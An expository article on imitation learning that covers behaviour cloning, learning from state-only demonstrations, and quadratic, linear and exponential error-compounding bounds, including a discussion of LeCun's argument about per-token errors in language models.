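# Imitation from state-only demonstrations and the compounding errors of behaviour cloning

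## Demonstrations, states and actions

In imitation learning, a machine learning system learns a task from examples of another agent performing it. The main alternative, reinforcement learning, uses trial and error to improve a numerical score. Engineers turn to imitation when that score is hard to write down, for instance when success shows only in camera images, as Liu, Gupta and colleagues point out in *Imitation from Observation* (2017). Most imitation methods need a recording of both the situations the demonstrator met and what the demonstrator did in each. Other methods need only the situations, which is useful because there is plenty of video of people doing things but few records of their exact motor commands.

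### A car kept in its lane

Suppose a car has to stay in its lane for one minute while a computer sets the steering ten times a second. The *state* is the situation at one time step, here the car's distance from the middle of the lane, its heading, its speed and the bend of the road ahead. The *action* is what the agent does at that step, here the steering angle it sets. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for every state, or a probability for each action. It is usually written $\pi(a \mid s)$, the probability of action $a$ in state $s$. The *horizon*, $H$, is the number of steps in the task, which is 600 for this minute of driving. The current state and action determine the probability of each possible next state, since a gust of wind or a patch of ice can randomly change where the car ends up. Researchers call this a Markov decision process.

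When the learner gets only part of the state, that part is better called an *observation*. A single frame from a camera behind the windscreen is an observation, because it shows the lane markings but not the car's speed. The literature does not always keep to this distinction. The survey *Recent Advances in Imitation Learning from Observation* (Torabi, Warnell and Stone, 2019) counts video frames as state information in its abstract and as partial information a page later.

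A *reward function* assigns each state or step a number for how desirable it is. For the car, it could be 1 for every step inside the lane and 0 for every step outside, so that a perfect minute scores 600. Reward functions are the usual mathematical model of preferences. An imitation learner normally has no access to one, but an evaluator may use it to measure the learner's loss, which is the expert's expected total reward minus the learner's. Inverse reinforcement learning methods try to infer the reward function from the expert's behaviour. Burnwal, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Observation*, call that problem ill-defined because many reward functions can explain the same policy.

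The *expert* is whoever or whatever produced the demonstrations, and need not be skilled. A driver who drives too close to the kerb is an expert in this sense, and a learner that copies her well will do the same. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, stress that imitation does not in general aim to outperform the expert, and that errors in the demonstrations can pass into the learner. The expert can also be a program, such as a slow planner whose decisions a small, fast network learns to reproduce.

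One more quantity matters throughout. The *state distribution* of a policy is how often that policy visits each state, averaged over the task:

$$d_\pi(s) = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=1}^{H} P(s_t = s \mid \pi).$$

For tasks with no fixed end, Burnwal and colleagues use a discounted version, $(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t P(s_t = s \mid \pi)$, where $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that gives early steps more weight. In both versions, the distribution depends on the policy as well as the road. A careful driver's distribution is nearly all concentrated near the middle of the lane, while a drunk driver's on the same road spreads to both verges.

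### Behaviour cloning and the states it never covers

*Behaviour cloning* treats imitation as ordinary supervised learning. The expert drives, a recorder saves $N$ pairs of state and action, and training searches for the policy that minimises

$$\hat{L}(\pi) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log \pi(a_i \mid s_i).$$

Each term is a penalty that grows as the policy assigns a lower probability to the expert's action. The penalty is about 0.1 if that probability is 0.9, and about 4.6 if it is 0.01. In *Behavioral Cloning from Observation*, Torabi, Warnell and Stone (2018) write the same objective as maximum likelihood, which means finding the policy that makes the recorded actions jointly most probable. For a continuous action such as a steering angle, the policy commonly outputs a bell curve over angles. If the curve's width is fixed, the objective reduces to the squared difference between predicted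 and recorded angles.

Burnwal and colleagues derive the formula differently, starting from the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. They look for the policy whose action probabilities are closest to the expert's. Averaged over the expert's states, this divergence differs from the expected cloning loss only by a term that measures the randomness in the expert's own choices, which training cannot change.

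The learner does not drive during training, so cloning is safe and takes few resources. Its weakness is that the objective averages only over states from the expert's distribution, and so imposes no penalty for what the policy does in states outside the recording. When the clone drives, it meets states from its own distribution. The difference between the states a policy trained on and those it meets when it acts is called *distribution shift*.

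Dean Pomerleau encountered the problem at Carnegie Mellon University with ALVINN, a small neural network that steered a converted Chevrolet van. In *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (1991), he trained it on camera images paired with the direction in which a person was steering at that moment. Because people drive down the middle of the road, the training data contained no examples of a vehicle that had strayed and needed to get back, although the van was bound to stray a little once the network drove alone. If the van drifts 30 centimetres to the right, the camera image differs from everything in training and the steering is closer to a guess. A bad guess takes the van further out, where the images are even less like the training data. *Compounding error* is the term for early errors causing later ones in this way, so that the loss grows faster than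 linearly with the horizon.

Pomerleau generated the missing examples artificially. Software shifted each camera image seven times to the left and seven to the right, in steps of 0.25 metres, so that the van appeared up to 1.75 metres out of position, and adjusted the driver's steering direction to match. He also kept a buffer of 200 road scenes and replaced only 15 at a time, so that the network would not forget how to take bends during a long straight stretch. After training on about five minutes of human driving at roughly 4 miles per hour, the network drove at up to 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed. The method works for road driving because simple geometry gives both the view from a displaced car and the steering that corrects for it. Nobody has a comparable formula for how a half-folded shirt looks after a slightly wrong tug, or for what an expert folder would do next.

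### Three things a learner may have to work with

Imitation methods differ mainly in which of three resources they use: the expert's action labels, practice in the environment, and answers from the expert on request.

Action labels are the $a_i$ in the cloning objective, the steering angles stored with the states. A full demonstration is a sequence $(s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \dots)$. A *state-only demonstration* omits the action labels, leaving $(s_0, s_1, s_2, \dots)$, so the sum that cloning minimises cannot be computed.

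Practice, or *interaction*, means the learner's own trial steps. Torabi and colleagues (2018) count one interaction for each time step at which the learner takes an action to gather new data and observes the resulting state. These steps take time and can be dangerous. A car that learns by experiment on city streets, for example, may kill someone. They count practice before the demonstration separately from practice after it. Practice beforehand can take place somewhere safer, and what the learner finds out about its own controls can be used for many tasks, whereas practice afterwards delays every new task.

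An expert can label states on request only while she is available, so this isn't possible with an archive of old video. For example, while a network steers a car, an instructor in the passenger seat can report the angle she would have chosen at each moment. Her answers label exactly the off-centre states that her own driving would never produce. But answering takes up her time, and naming the right action without feeling the car respond to it is harder than driving.

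Practice and the instructor's answers give a learner different knowledge, though they are easy to confuse because the learner usually has to drive into a state before it can ask about it. By practising, the car learns what happens when it turns the wheel, but not whether the instructor would have turned it. It can learn that from her answer, which doesn't include the effect of turning the wheel.

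| Approach | Expert's actions on record | Practice in the environment | Answers on request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | yes | none | no |
| Cloning with expert corrections | yes | yes, to reach the states to ask about | yes |
| Reconstructing the missing actions | no | some, often before the demonstration | no |
| Matching the expert's states by trial | no | usually a good deal, after the demonstration | no |

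### Why the actions are often missing

Some demonstrations automatically record actions as well as states. When a person teaches a robot by moving its arm by hand, the robot records its joint angles, which are states, and its joint torques, which serve as actions. Torabi and colleagues use this as their example of the conventional setting in the 2019 survey, and contrast it with online video, which provides only frames. A clip filmed from the car behind shows a driver's path down the lane but not the angle of her steering wheel. Motion capture also leaves out the actions. Markers or sensors on the body record its position, often very precisely, but not the muscle forces that moved it.

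If the demonstrator has a different body from the learner, even a perfect record of her actions would be of little use, because human muscle commands do not run a robot's motors. Burnwal and colleagues distinguish experts that match the learner, experts that share its states but respond differently to the same command, and experts with a different body. The second case is more common than it sounds, since two robots of the same make can differ through a mechanical fault, a low battery, a heavier load or a slippery floor. In the lane example, steering angles from a light hatchback would be wrong for a loaded van, but the van could still sensibly aim to follow the hatchback's path along the lane. Even the path is a limited guide, because a slow machine cannot keep pace with a fast one step for step.

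In *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning through Implicit Imitation*, Price and Boutilier (2011) consider experts who are unwilling or unable to help an observer, such as competitors with a reason to keep their skills to themselves and software agents from different developers with no common way to communicate. They also point out that when actions have partly random effects, an observer who sees every state generally still cannot tell which action was taken. If a car moves 10 centimetres to the left, the driver may have steered left or a crosswind may have blown from the right. Price and Boutilier conclude that it is much more reasonable to assume an observer can see the states than the actions behind them. Any method that tries to infer the actions afterwards faces the same ambiguity.

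### How the problem got its name

Cloning for driving goes back to ALVINN, though its first version learned from computed labels rather than from a human driver. Pomerleau described this network in *ALVINN* in 1988. It trained on 1,200 simulated road images, each labelled by a formula with the curve that would bring the vehicle to the centre of the road 7 metres ahead. On new simulated images, its output was within two units of the correct curve, on a 45-unit scale, about 90% of the time. It also drove a van along a 400-metre wooded path at half a metre per second. The simulated roads appeared in many positions and orientations, so the training set included off-centre views. Pomerleau already hoped to train the network on a human driver, but warned that it would then need examples of recovery as well as of accurate driving. By November 1990, he had a network that learned from a person at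 the wheel, described in *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*.

People were also learning from states alone before the approach had a name. In their 2019 survey, Torabi and colleagues point to two humanoid-robot projects from 2002. In one of them, *Movement Imitation with Nonlinear Dynamical Systems in Humanoid Robots*, Ijspeert, Nakanishi and Schaal used a suit to record 35 of a person's joint angles a hundred times a second during reaching, drawing and tennis swings, and fitted equations to the movements. The equations produced desired positions and velocities, and a separate controller used a model of the robot's mechanics to work out the motor commands. The method therefore worked without recorded actions, provided that model was already available.

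In *Humanoid Robot Learning and Game Playing Using PC-Based Vision*, Bentivegna, Ude and colleagues had a robot learn air hockey shots by watching a human player. Its cameras tracked the puck and paddles, and the researchers divided the play into moves they had defined by hand, such as a straight hit or a block. From the observed play, the robot learned which shot to attempt, where to hit the puck and how fast the puck should leave. The design also included practice, meant to take the robot beyond its teacher's level, but so far the robot had learned only to take shots.

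Liu and colleagues gave the problem its current name, "imitation-from-observation", in 2017. Besides lacking actions, their demonstrations were raw videos in which the viewpoint, surroundings and objects could all differ from the learner's own. The tasks included sweeping and ladling almonds. A year later, Torabi and colleagues credited them with the name and defined the problem more narrowly as using a set of state-only trajectories to find a policy that behaves like the expert, with as little practice after the demonstration as possible.

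Papers use several names for much the same thing: imitation from observation (IfO or ILFO), learning from observation (LfO) and state-only imitation learning. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis prefer "implicit imitation". Price and Boutilier used that term earlier, but their learner also has its own reward function and uses the expert's movements as hints about what is possible and worthwhile, without having to copy them.

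Under any of these names, the learner has less information than a behaviour cloner, because a state-only demonstration is a full demonstration without its actions. Yet the state-only learner sometimes ends up closer to the expert. Losing the actions cannot itself be the reason, since anyone with full demonstrations could discard them. The likely reason is practice, which most state-only methods use and plain cloning does not. That leaves open how a learner with less information can do better, and how much practice it needs.

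## How small cloning errors grow with the length of the task

Practice is worth the effort and risk only if cloning without it goes badly wrong. The standard estimate, from Ross and Bagnell's *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010), is that the clone's loss can grow with the square of the horizon. Later work has qualified that estimate considerably, mainly by studying what determines the size of the clone's error at each step.

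### Where the square comes from

Each step has a cost between 0 and 1, for instance 1 if the car is outside its lane, and $J(\pi)$ is the expected total cost of policy $\pi$ over $H$ steps. Suppose the expert's policy $\pi^*$ is deterministic, meaning it always takes the same action in the same state. Let $\epsilon_t$ be the probability that the clone would choose a different action from the expert in the state the expert reaches at step $t$. The average of $\epsilon_t$ over the $H$ steps, $\epsilon$, is the clone's error rate on the states the expert visits. Engineers can estimate it on demonstrations held out from training.

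Now let the clone drive. Until its first mistake it has done exactly what the expert would have done, so it is still in the expert's states, and the chance that its first mistake comes at step $t$ is at most $\epsilon_t$. From then on, nothing in its training limits what it does. At worst, it pays 1 for that step and for every later one, which makes $H - t + 1$ in total. Adding up over all the times at which the first mistake could come gives

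$$J(\pi) - J(\pi^*) \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{H} \epsilon_t\,(H - t + 1) \;\le\; H \sum_{t=1}^{H} \epsilon_t \;=\; H^2\epsilon.$$

A longer task offers more chances to make a first mistake, and each mistake can affect more later steps. Both effects are proportional to the task length $H$, so their combined effect is proportional to $H^2$.

Suppose the clone has a 0.001 chance of making an error at each step while it is on course, and cannot get back on course after an error. Its loss is 1 for each step off course, including the step on which it errs. The probability that it is off course at step $t$ is then $1 - 0.999^t$, and its expected loss is the sum of these probabilities over all steps of the task. If it always got back on course by the next step, its expected loss would be 0.001 per step.

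| Steps | Bound, $H^2\epsilon$ | Expected loss, no way back | Expected loss, errors undone at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 4.9 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 368 | 1 |

If the clone can't return to the course after leaving it, a task ten times as long leads to about 75 times as much loss. The factor would be closer to 100 if the loss had no ceiling, but the clone can leave the course only once, and it has a 63% chance of doing so over 1,000 steps.

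When errors are equally likely at every step, the loss stays below about half the bound, because late errors do little damage. To reach the full bound, the errors must come at the very start. *Imitation Learning & Behavioral Cloning* (Janson, 2024), a set of Harvard lecture slides, gives an example with three states. The expert starts in $s_0$, moves to $s_1$ and stays there, collecting a reward of 1 per step and $H - 1$ in total. The clone behaves perfectly in $s_1$, but in $s_0$ it takes the wrong action with probability $H\epsilon$. That action leads to $s_2$, where the clone stays and earns nothing. Since the expert spends only one step in $H$ at $s_0$, the clone's average error rate on the expert's states is $H\epsilon / H = \epsilon$. Its expected loss is $H\epsilon(H-1)$. With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and 100 steps, the clone goes wrong one time in ten and loses 99 each time, which averages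 9.9 against a bound of 10. The expert would have acted differently in $s_2$ but never goes there, so the error rate does not count the clone's mistakes in that state.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the clone's cost in Ross and Bagnell's original example as $(1 - \epsilon H)J(\pi^*) + H^2\epsilon$. The clone incurs the maximum cost of $H$ with probability $\epsilon H$, and otherwise does as well as the expert.

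How fast the error grows also depends on how the task is scored. A grasping task might give one point if the robot is holding the object at the end and none otherwise, so the robot can lose only one point, however early it slips. *Off-Policy Evaluation via Off-Policy Classification* (2019) adapts Ross and Bagnell's proof to tasks of this kind and gets a bound of $H\epsilon$. Some of the quadratic growth therefore arises because a longer task has more reward to lose.

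### Letting the expert label the learner's states

The problems start in states that the expert never shows, so Ross and colleagues proposed asking the expert what to do in those states. Their algorithm, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), first trains a policy by ordinary cloning. That policy then acts while the expert names the action she would have taken in each state it reaches. The algorithm adds these labelled states to the earlier data, trains a new policy on all of it, and repeats. In the early rounds, the expert can also choose the action for a fraction of the steps, because the learner might otherwise spend most of its time in states that a better policy would never visit.

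Ross and colleagues compared plain cloning with DAgger on the racing game Super Tux Kart, using a human expert and a track floating in space that the kart could fall off. Each round added one lap of data, about 1,000 labelled images. Plain cloning did not improve with more laps, because the expert's laps were nearly all alike and contained few examples of recovery. After 15 rounds, DAgger produced a policy that never fell off. In the platform game Super Mario Bros., cloned policies often left Mario stuck against an obstacle. The expert always jumped well before reaching one, so the demonstrations never covered being stuck. Policies trained with DAgger also got stuck in the early rounds, but the expert labelled those situations and later policies learned to get out of them.

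How much the labels help depends on whether the expert could repair the learner's mistakes. Let $Q_t(s,a)$ be the expected cost of taking action $a$ in state $s$ at step $t$ and then handing control to the expert for the rest of the task. The *recoverability* parameter $u$ is an upper limit on the damage from one wrong action:

$$Q_t(s,a) - Q_t(s,\pi^*(s)) \le u \quad \text{for every action } a \text{ and every state } s \text{ the learner visits at step } t.$$

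On a wide, dry road, $u$ is small, because if the learner jerks the wheel and the instructor takes over, the car is back in the middle of its lane within a second or two. Beside a cliff, $u$ can be as large as the number of steps left.

To get a bound from $u$, imagine a series of drives in which the learner has the wheel for the first $t$ steps and the expert for the rest. The cost is $J(\pi^*)$ at $t = 0$ and $J(\pi)$ at $t = H$. Raising $t$ by one changes the driver for a single step, in a state that the learner itself has reached, and this adds at most $u$ times the chance that the two would act differently there. Summing the $H$ increases gives

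$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uH\epsilon',$$

where $\epsilon'$ is the learner's error rate on *its own* states. With $u = 10$ and $\epsilon' = 0.001$, the extra cost is at most 1 over 100 steps and 10 over 1,000. If $u$ is close to $H$, the bound is quadratic again.

Cloning does not get this linear bound, even when the expert is very good at recovering, because its training does nothing to keep $\epsilon'$ small. DAgger gets it by training on the states its own policies reach. Ross and colleagues prove that after a number of rounds roughly proportional to $uH$, at least one of DAgger's policies has an extra cost of at most $uH\epsilon_N$ plus a constant, where $\epsilon_N$ is the average loss of the best single policy on the states from all the rounds. This loss can be larger than cloning's $\epsilon$, since the policy has to be right both in ordinary states and in the unusual states earlier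 policies reached.

### What no learner can avoid

One demonstration would be enough to solve the three-state task, because it shows the right action in $s_0$. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) makes this point about Ross and Bagnell's original example, where a cloner given a single demonstration has no loss. The example shows how much damage a policy with error rate $\epsilon$ can do, but not that cloning would produce such a policy.

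Rajaraman and colleagues therefore asked how the loss depends on the number of demonstrations, $n$, for the best learner anyone could design. They studied the *tabular* setting, in which there are $|\mathcal{S}|$ separate states, the learner cannot use similarities between them, and the right action in a state may differ from one time step to the next. For a deterministic expert, they found that cloning's expected loss is at most a constant times

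$$\frac{|\mathcal{S}|H^2}{n},$$

and that no learner can guarantee a better rate. The square of the horizon is therefore a property of the problem in this setting, and a cleverer training objective will not remove it.

The difficulty comes from rare states. If the expert visits a state at a given step once in $n$ runs on average, there is about a 37% chance that it appears in none of the $n$ demonstrations. With 50 such states and 1,000 demonstrations, the learner would be in a state missing from the demonstrations on about 1.8% of steps. The demonstrations don't show what the expert does there or where each action leads, so the learner has to guess. Rajaraman and colleagues construct a task in which bad guesses have lasting consequences, so the error again grows with $H^2$.

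The same limit holds for a learner that acts for $n$ episodes and can ask the expert about every state it reaches, so DAgger cannot improve on cloning in the worst case. This is consistent with DAgger's guarantee, because when a wrong guess cannot be undone, $u$ is about as large as $H$ and the guarantee is also quadratic in $H$.

Knowing the dynamics, meaning the probability of each next state for every state and action, does help. Rajaraman and colleagues designed an algorithm, MIMIC-MD, that copies the expert wherever the demonstrations show an action. In the remaining states it chooses actions so that its overall state distribution comes as close as possible to the expert's. For a deterministic expert, its loss is at most a constant times

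$$\min\left\{\frac{|\mathcal{S}|H^{3/2}}{n},\; H\sqrt{\frac{|\mathcal{S}|}{n}}\right\}.$$

Compared with cloning, the left-hand term is smaller by a factor of $\sqrt{H}$, which is 10 for a task of 100 steps. The right-hand term grows only linearly with the horizon but shrinks more slowly as the number of demonstrations increases. No algorithm can achieve a rate below $|\mathcal{S}|H/n$, even if it knows the dynamics exactly.

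In the lane example, a learner that knows how steering moves the car can work out, without a demonstration, that turning left from the right-hand verge leads back to where the expert drives. Practice can therefore make up for some missing information, although it teaches the learner the dynamics only approximately and only for what it has tried.

### When the horizon drops out

A tabular learner must learn the right action separately for step 5 and step 500. A neural network that steers a car uses the same weights at both steps, so what it learns from one part of the drive can help in another. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) analysed cloning for policies of this kind. The analysis assumes that the set of policies the learner can choose from, $\Pi$, contains the expert's policy, and that training minimises the log loss, the cloning objective $\hat{L}(\pi)$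 given earlier.

The core of the result is easiest to see when $\Pi$ is finite and all its policies are deterministic. Minimising the log loss then means picking any policy that reproduces every recorded action. Consider a policy that would disagree with the expert *somewhere* along a demonstration with probability more than $p$. The chance that $n$ independent demonstrations all fail to expose it is less than $(1-p)^n$, which is at most $e^{-pn}$. There are at most $|\Pi|$ such policies, so the chance that any of them survives is at most $|\Pi|e^{-pn}$. To bring this down to a small number $\delta$, set $p = \log(|\Pi|/\delta)/n$. If the total reward for the whole task lies between 0 and $R$, a clone that disagrees with the expert somewhere loses at most $R$, and so with probability at least $1-\delta$

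$$\text{loss} \;\le\; R\,\frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

This argument does not depend on the length of a demonstration. With a million candidate policies, $\delta = 0.05$ and 1,000 demonstrations, the chance of any disagreement over a whole run is at most 1.7%, whether the run has 100 steps or 10,000. If the score is the fraction of the drive spent in the lane, then $R = 1$ and the bound on the loss does not depend on the horizon $H$, but if the car earns 1 per step, then $R = H$ and the loss can grow linearly with $H$.

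Real networks output probabilities, and the policies they can represent do not form a finite set. The log loss suits them because, summed over a demonstration, it equals the negative logarithm of the probability the policy gives to the whole sequence of actions. Training on it therefore fits entire sequences. Foster, Block and Misra use this fact to extend the result beyond the simple case, with a more general measure of the complexity of $\Pi$ in place of $\log|\Pi|$.

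All this may seem to conflict with the quadratic bounds, but the results hold different things fixed as the task gets longer.

| Result, with a reward or cost of up to 1 per step | Held fixed as $H$ grows | Growth of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ross and Bagnell's bound | error rate per step on the expert's states | $H^2$ |
| DAgger's guarantee | error rate per step on the learner's states, and $u$ | $H$ |
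| Rajaraman and colleagues' tabular limit | demonstrations and number of states | $H^2$ |
| Foster, Block and Misra's bound, deterministic expert | demonstrations and complexity of $\Pi$ | $H$ |

Ross and Bagnell take the per-step error $\epsilon$ as given. In the three-state example, the chance of going wrong somewhere is $p = H\epsilon$, so the loss of about $H \times H\epsilon$ equals $Hp$. Keeping $\epsilon$ constant as $H$ grows means assuming that the clone becomes more likely to fail on a complete run. Foster, Block and Misra show that, under their assumptions, the chance of failure on a complete run stays constant as $H$ grows if the number of demonstrations is fixed.

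The new bound is also consistent with the tabular limit. If a policy can choose a different action for each state at each time step, there are $|\mathcal{A}|^{|\mathcal{S}|H}$ deterministic policies, where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions, and the logarithm of that number is $|\mathcal{S}|H\log|\mathcal{A}|$. Substituting this into the new bound with $R = H$ gives $|\mathcal{S}|H^2\log|\mathcal{A}|/n$, which matches Rajaraman and colleagues' rate apart from the factor $\log|\mathcal{A}|$. Using the same policy at every time step removes the extra factor of $H$.

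Foster, Block and Misra also prove that access to the expert during training cannot improve on cloning's rate without further assumptions about the policy class. For tasks with rewards at every step, the error of cloning with log loss already grows linearly with the length of the task. DAgger needed access to the expert during training to achieve linear growth.

Experts who choose at random are harder to clone because the learner has to estimate probabilities, and an estimate from $n$ examples is typically off by an amount proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$. In a small discounted task from *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (2020), the expert picks the good action 90% of the time at the start, the clone picks it 85% of the time, and that choice determines all later rewards. The expert earns 0.8 of the maximum and the clone 0.7. An error of five percentage points is about what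 to expect from 36 demonstrations, and halving it would take 144. Foster, Block and Misra's bound for random experts shrinks at this slower $1/\sqrt{n}$ rate in general, though it still has no separate dependence on $H$ once the total reward is normalised. Rajaraman and colleagues keep a rate close to $1/n$ for random experts in the tabular setting, but their result is an average over possible datasets, in which overestimates and underestimates can cancel.

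Foster, Block and Misra also tested the prediction with trained networks as experts, normalising the rewards so that longer tasks did not offer a higher total. For Walker2d, a simulated two-legged walker, the clone's loss with a given number of demonstrations did not depend on the horizon. For an Atari game it fell slightly as the horizon grew, perhaps because longer demonstrations contain more examples. They also ran an experiment on generating text from Dyck languages, which consist of correctly nested brackets, and present it as evidence that the theory is relevant to language models. However, brackets follow a simple rule, and ordinary prose may need a much more complex policy as it gets longer, in which case the bound would grow with length through its complexity term.

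### Experts that the learner cannot represent

The assumption that $\Pi$ contains the expert is strong. DAgger's kart, for example, computed its steering as a weighted sum of the pixel colours in a 25-by-19-pixel image, and probably no set of weights could reproduce a human player. The Mario expert was a planning program with access to the game's internal state and an exact simulation of the future, whereas the learner received only features of the screen. If the planner presses different buttons in two internal states that look the same on screen, no policy based on the screen can match it.

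In such cases, which researchers call *misspecified*, more demonstrations do not reduce the error to zero. If even the best available policy errs on 0.1% of the expert's states, $\epsilon$ stays near 0.001 however much data the learner has, and Ross and Bagnell's assumption of a fixed error per step becomes realistic. More data would then not lower the expected losses of 4.9 and 368 in the earlier example, provided the clone's errors are spread evenly and it cannot recover from them.

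Interaction has a clearer advantage when the policy is too limited to copy the expert exactly. Such a policy has to make some mistakes, and cloning only minimises its prediction error on the expert's states, so the remaining mistakes can be very harmful once the policy is in control. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) studies interactive learners in this setting, since they can train on the states they will meet. It also presents a method for when expert data are scarce, which uses other recorded data to reduce the amount of interaction needed. Its experiments on simulated continuous control examine which states a learner should restart from when it practises. The choice matters because a learner that always restarts at the beginning may spend most of its practice on early mistakes and seldom reach the later parts of the task.

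Foster, Block and Misra's result therefore does not settle whether a real system needs practice. To decide that, the system's designers would have to know how closely their network can match the expert. A low error on held-out demonstrations is only partial evidence of a close match, because even a very low error per step can add up over a long task.

### Does a fixed error per token doom long outputs?

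The same question has come up in a well-known argument about language models. These models produce text one *token* at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Training a model to predict the next token of human text is behaviour cloning, with the text so far as the state and the next token as the action. The computer scientist Yann LeCun argues that this way of producing text has a fatal flaw. According to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*, one of his slides gave the probability that an answer of $n$ tokens is correct as

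$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n,$$

where $e$ is the chance that any one token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. In posts reproduced on a Japanese wiki page, *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, he accepts that training can make $e$ smaller but maintains that it cannot eliminate the problem.

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, calculates from the formula that the chance of a correct answer halves about every 70 tokens when the per-token error chance $e$ is 1%, and about every 700 when it is 0.1%. Miranda accepts the algebra and identifies the assumptions behind it: the error chance is the same at every position, errors are independent, and no error can be repaired. LeCun called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, according to Sawtell-Rickson (2025) in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*.

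LeCun's clone, like the one in the first example, cannot recover from an error, but it is scored only once, at the end. For small $e$, the formula is close to $1 - ne$, so the chance of failure at first grows in proportion to length, as in the grasping task. The formula predicts almost certain failure on long outputs only if $e$ stays fixed as $n$ grows, and Foster, Block and Misra's analysis shows that producing text token by token does not imply a fixed $e$. Under their conditions, the chance that the whole output departs from the expert's stays below a bound that does not grow with length, so the average error per token falls roughly as $1/n$.

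But text does not fit those conditions well. People write in many different ways, so the expert is far from deterministic. No one knows whether any available network can represent human writing, and if none can, a fixed error per token is plausible again. The guarantee also covers only outputs of the same length as the demonstrations, so it offers little assurance about a model writing much longer texts than it was trained on. However, a model's text can differ from what a particular person would have written and still be correct. The theory rebuts LeCun's claim that compounding errors are inevitable, but it does not show that actual models avoid them.

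The possibility of recovery is probably the more important objection in practice. Suppose a model goes off track with probability 0.001 per token and, once off track, recovers with probability 0.1 per token. In the long run it is off track about 1% of the time, however much it writes. Under LeCun's formula with the same error chance, a 10,000-token answer would be correct about once in 22,000 attempts. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Contra LeCun on Autoregressive LLMs are doomed* similarly argues that a model reasoning in writing can notice and correct a wrong answer, so the chance of error can fall as well as rise with length. Recovery helps only when a later correction counts, as when a mathematician crosses out a false step in a draft. A program that has deleted the wrong file cannot always get it back.

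Ross and colleagues' paper includes an early, small-scale test of a learner that uses its own outputs as inputs. They trained models to read handwritten words one letter at a time, using the previous predicted letter to help identify the next. A model that ignored the previous letter got 82% of characters right. One trained with the correct previous letter, the equivalent of cloning, got 83.6%, and one trained with DAgger got 85.5%. The cloned model's mistakes could mislead its next guess, but it still did better than the model that ignored context. Each new letter came with its own image, so one wrong guess did not ruin the rest of the word. A language model does not get a new image at each step, though the output of a test program or a prompt that restates the problem can help in a similar way.

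In a debate with LeCun reported by The Decoder, Adam Brown pointed out that current models solve Mathematical Olympiad problems that were not in their training data. Written solutions to such problems, including the working, can run to thousands of tokens, so models would rarely succeed if each token had even a 0.1% chance of an irreparable error. Their success could mean that the chance is much smaller, or that they make frequent errors and repair them.

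Miranda proposes to separate these explanations by measuring how success falls with length when a model works with a *verifier*, a program such as the proof checker Lean that rejects invalid steps and lets the model try again. If a curve that allows for recovery fits better than $(1-e)^n$, the formula does not describe the model and verifier together, though it may still describe a model working without checks. The post reports no results from this experiment.

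## Exponential error growth when actions are continuous

The bounds so far are based on how often the clone's action differs from the expert's. When actions are steering angles or motor commands, the size of each error also matters, as does whether the system amplifies or shrinks it over later steps. Suppose a clone's first action leaves a robot 0.001 away from where the expert would be. If each later step multiplies this deviation by 1.1, it reaches about 0.12 after 50 steps and 14 after 100. If each step multiplies it by 0.9, the deviation never exceeds 0.01, even with a new error of 0.001 at every step, because the sum 0.001 + 0.0009 + 0.00081 + ... converges to 0.001/(1 − 0.9) = 0.01.

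### Why counting exact matches fails

A clone that steers 3.0001 degrees where the expert steered 3 makes an error in Ross and Bagnell's sense. A policy that outputs real numbers will nearly always differ slightly from the expert, so its error rate $\epsilon$ is close to 1. The bound $H^2\epsilon$ is then about $H^2$, which is uninformative because the loss cannot exceed $H$.

*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) gives a precise example in which a learner must estimate an unknown function on the interval from 0 to 1. The function's slope never exceeds 1, and the learner sees its exact value at $n$ random points. The learner can reduce its typical error to about $1/n$, but in the worst case it has zero chance of matching the function exactly at a new point. Foster, Block and Misra's log-loss guarantee has the same problem,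 because for a deterministic expert it also depends on exact matches.

Rounding the actions, say to tenths of a degree, makes exact matches possible again. But the rounding error remains however many demonstrations there are, and the system may amplify it. Cao and Xie (2026), in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization*, prove that the resulting loss grows only polynomially with the horizon if the system is stable and nearby states lead to nearly the same action probabilities. They also show that the clone's error can still grow exponentially if the clone's and the expert's actions merely change gradually with the state.

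### Stable systems and stable experts

A system is *stable*, in the strong sense that Simchowitz and colleagues use, if the effects of any disturbance die away exponentially. Take two runs of the same system, with states $s_t$ and $s'_t$ and actions $a_t$ and $a'_t$. There must be constants $C \ge 1$ and $\rho$ between 0 and 1 such that

$$\|s_{t+1} - s'_{t+1}\| \;\le\; C\rho^{t}\,\|s_1 - s'_1\| + \sum_{k=1}^{t} C\rho^{\,t-k}\,\|a_k - a'_k\|.$$

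The first term bounds the remaining effect of a difference in starting states, and the sum bounds the remaining effect of all differences in actions since then. If $C = 1$, $\rho = 0.9$, the starting states are the same and the actions differ by 0.001 at each step, the right-hand side stays below 0.01, as in the opening example.

A system is *open-loop* stable if this holds when the actions follow a fixed list, whatever the state. It is *closed-loop* stable under a policy if this holds while the policy reacts to the state, where $a_k$ and $a'_k$ are now small perturbations added to the policy's actions. A pendulum hanging in oil is open-loop stable. A broom balanced upright on a hand is not, but a skilled person can make it closed-loop stable.

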